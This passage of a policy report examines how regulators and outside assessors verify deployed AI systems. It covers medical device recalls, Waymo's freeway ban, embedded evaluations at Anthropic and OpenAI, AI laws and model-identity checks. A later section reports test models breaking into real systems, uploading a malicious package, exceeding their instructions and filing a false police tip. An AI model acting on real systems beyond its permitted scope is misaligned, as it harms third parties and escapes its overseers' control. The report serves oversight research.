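|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

These causes account for 180 of the events, leaving only two in the study's remaining category, changes made after a device went on sale. This small number does not show that updates are safe, because the study excluded software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. If a company repaired a bad update with another update and did not call it a recall, the figures would not include it.

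About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect investor pressure to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that recall figures count only the failures somebody found, and large companies sell to more hospitals, where more people could find a fault.

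A later study found weaker evidence that a lack of clinical studies predicts recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. But after adjustment for other differences, devices with no information about such a study had an estimated recall risk 1.39 times as high, with a range from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

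Ren and colleagues also searched for public warnings about each device in the FDA's database of adverse events and in safety notices from 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no warning in either source. They matched records by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some warnings. Even so, anyone relying on these sources would have had no sign of trouble with about half of the recalled devices.

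### Why adverse-event reports miss a gradual decline

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined these reports for AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices.

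Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. They may not be the worst products, because the database does not record how often people use each device, and their manufacturers may be more careful about reporting. All the reports lacked the location of the event, and 73% lacked information about whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general.

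The seriousness of an event was also hard to judge. Two reports recorded deaths, but the descriptions gave no reason to blame the device for either. A platform that lets staff monitor patients remotely, much like the invented alarm, had only two reports. Both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended people, which is a very serious fault in such a product.

More complete reports would still miss many problems with learning systems, because some errors are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction was not necessarily wrong. But if the device predicts 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are clearly wrong.

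Gradual drift is hard to report for the same reason. Suppose the alarm's detection rate falls from 90% to 85% on a ward with 200 episodes of instability a year. The alarm misses 30 episodes instead of 20, or less than one extra a month. The nurses already know it misses some, so they have no reason to report a malfunction. Across 50 such wards, missed episodes rise from 1,000 to 1,500, far more than chance would explain. The manufacturer could easily see this if it collected the total number of episodes as well as the complaints.

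Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on changes to training data, conditions of use and performance. In September 2025, the FDA requested public comment in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* on which measurements and data sources work in practice and what should trigger a response. The request imposed no new duties. The agency addressed monitoring again in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, which did not change policy either.

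### California takes Waymo off the freeway

Failures are easier to detect when they happen on a public road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the conditions in which a driverless car may operate, called its operational design domain. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, filed a statement and map of its approved domain with another state regulator after the DMV approved changes in November 2025.

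On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had appeared to try to drive around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the DMV also cited similar incidents in May, after which Waymo had accepted restrictions and made corrections. The ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that its new corrections work.

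Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions, Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's own analysis, the company's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure and the DMV's complaint can both be right, because a car that is safer overall may still endanger people working in a closed lane.

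The DMV could act quickly for several reasons. Workers, police and other drivers could see the failures, and one driver filmed the car that approached the traffic break. The permit also covered different kinds of road, so the DMV could remove freeways and leave city streets. Waymo controls its whole fleet, so it could take every car off the freeway without finding the owners.

But the DMV had also intervened after the May incidents, and the cars entered a construction zone again. A regulator that narrows a permitted domain still needs to check that the repair worked before widening the domain again.

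California's 2026 rules for driverless cars include another limit that is easy to check. Emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and a company whose cars disobey may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Limits on a general-purpose model can't be drawn on a map. A regulator could tell its developer to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, but checking compliance would take extensive testing, and the most informative tests require access to the company's systems.

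### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, AI companies promised outsiders much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic's criteria for such evaluators include expertise in testing advanced models. They also include independence, so evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

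The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, as Сизов explains in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

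Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's November assessment of a claim close to one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, the one for AI doubling the rate of AI progress. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models.

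They estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If the earlier rate is 1, the increase is 0.9, of which AI accounts for 0.72. Without AI's contribution, the rate would have been about 1.18, so AI multiplied it by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. At the top of the interval, the same calculation gives about 2.1. The evidence therefore does not settle whether AI has doubled the rate of progress, even if the index measures the right thing.

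The access also let METR find a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that nobody could have found from the public report alone. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly said AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In a confidential version of its report, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

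The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

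### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
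| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI, mainly for its own staff |

The terms limit what the assessors can publish. Apollo Research may not report what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that the organisation can explain publicly how such limits affected its work.

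Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out further conditions. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

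That restriction matters because some of the greatest risks may arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that testing only the final version would have missed recent incidents that began earlier in development.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings.

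The announced assessments mostly examine how models behave and whether safeguards work. None is mainly meant to check whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, so OpenAI's declarations about such abilities still rest largely on its own tests. Assessments would serve this purpose better if they followed Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which recommends building each one around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove.

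### Laws that require publication, and laws that allow testing

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to these assessments voluntarily and could presumably end them. Several laws now impose duties on developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Start | Main duties | Who tests a capability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The developer, or assessors it chooses |
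| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The developer, or assessors it chooses |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Possibly the auditor, depending on the work it does |
| The EU's AI Act | Enforcement powers from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses |

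California's law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The deadline for reporting an incident falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and these employees may know about a false declaration long before any regulator does.

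But the state has to prove that a statement was false, and the law gives it no general power to test the model first. The good-faith exception also covers a company that ran a weak test and honestly believed the result. The exception is fair to developers, but it gives them less reason to look hard for dangerous abilities.

The fines are small for the companies involved. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of their revenue. If a false claim has a 10% chance of being detected, a $1 million fine deters it only if it is worth less than $100,000 to the developer. Bad publicity and lawsuits may deter developers more.

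Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of these developers, and is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised in its framework and recorded the results correctly. That would expose invented results, but the auditor would have to run its own tests to find an ability the company had missed.

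The EU has the strongest powers to check a declaration. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

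The Commission can fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. It could therefore ask how much effort the developer put into eliciting a dangerous ability, and penalise a false answer without having to prove that the model has the ability. Its own evaluators would still have the usual difficulty proving that an ability is absent.

### Who noticed when models acted on real systems

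In 2026, several companies found that models under test had acted on real systems outside their own. These incidents are evidence of how quickly people detect failures they had not planned for.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, its September report, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. Testers working for the UK government reported a separate incident.

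Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. In the same period, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's agents had reached the open internet without the company's knowledge. Сизов notes that new cases of agents exceeding their instructions emerged every week or two from late August.

The clearest example of slow detection was minor. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so the police had little reason to contact Anthropic. The company reported the case on 9 October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

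The DMV learned of Waymo's failures within days because people on the road could see them. People affected by an AI agent's actions may see only a strange file or another spam message, and may never learn where it came from. The company has the full record of what its model did, but somebody has to search it. The number of incidents a company discloses therefore depends partly on how carefully it looks, and a company that has disclosed none may have had none or may not have checked.

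State reporting laws probably would not have required companies to disclose most of these cases. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. A false tip that ends up in a spam folder is none of these, even though it shows the company's controls failed.

### Is the tested model the one in service?

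An assessor's result applies to the version the assessor tested. A customer usually sees only a product name and the model's answers, and the company can replace the model behind that name without telling anyone.

Customers can sometimes detect a change by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with those of the original models, whose weights Meta had published. In 11 of 31 cases, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. A provider might have compressed the model to save money, for example. If a model's weights are secret, nobody outside the company can compare it with the original, but customers can still compare its current answers with its earlier ones.

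Two models could give identical answers and still be different, since a stronger model can imitate a weaker one. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, provides stronger evidence that they are the same. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. An assessor could record the hash of the model it tested, and the company could later show that the model in service has the same hash.

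The company could still calculate the hash from one file and run another. Some chips can sign a statement about which software they have loaded, and the company could attach the statement to each answer. Customers would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company. The hash would also have to cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model. Companies change these often, so assessors would have to decide which changes require a new test.

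If a model's developer publishes its weights, anyone can calculate the hash and repeat the tests, which makes false claims much easier to expose. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, but the order would not erase copies people had already downloaded or undo any fine-tuning. If 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and 99% delete them, 100 copies remain, and each owner can make more.

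Waymo could take its cars off the freeway in every market at once, and the alarm's manufacturer could send hospitals an earlier version of its software. A developer of open-weight models cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so outside testing of a capability ceiling is most useful before release. The developer could give several independent teams the weights under contract for a few months, let them fine-tune the model as attackers would, and publish their results before deciding whether to release it.
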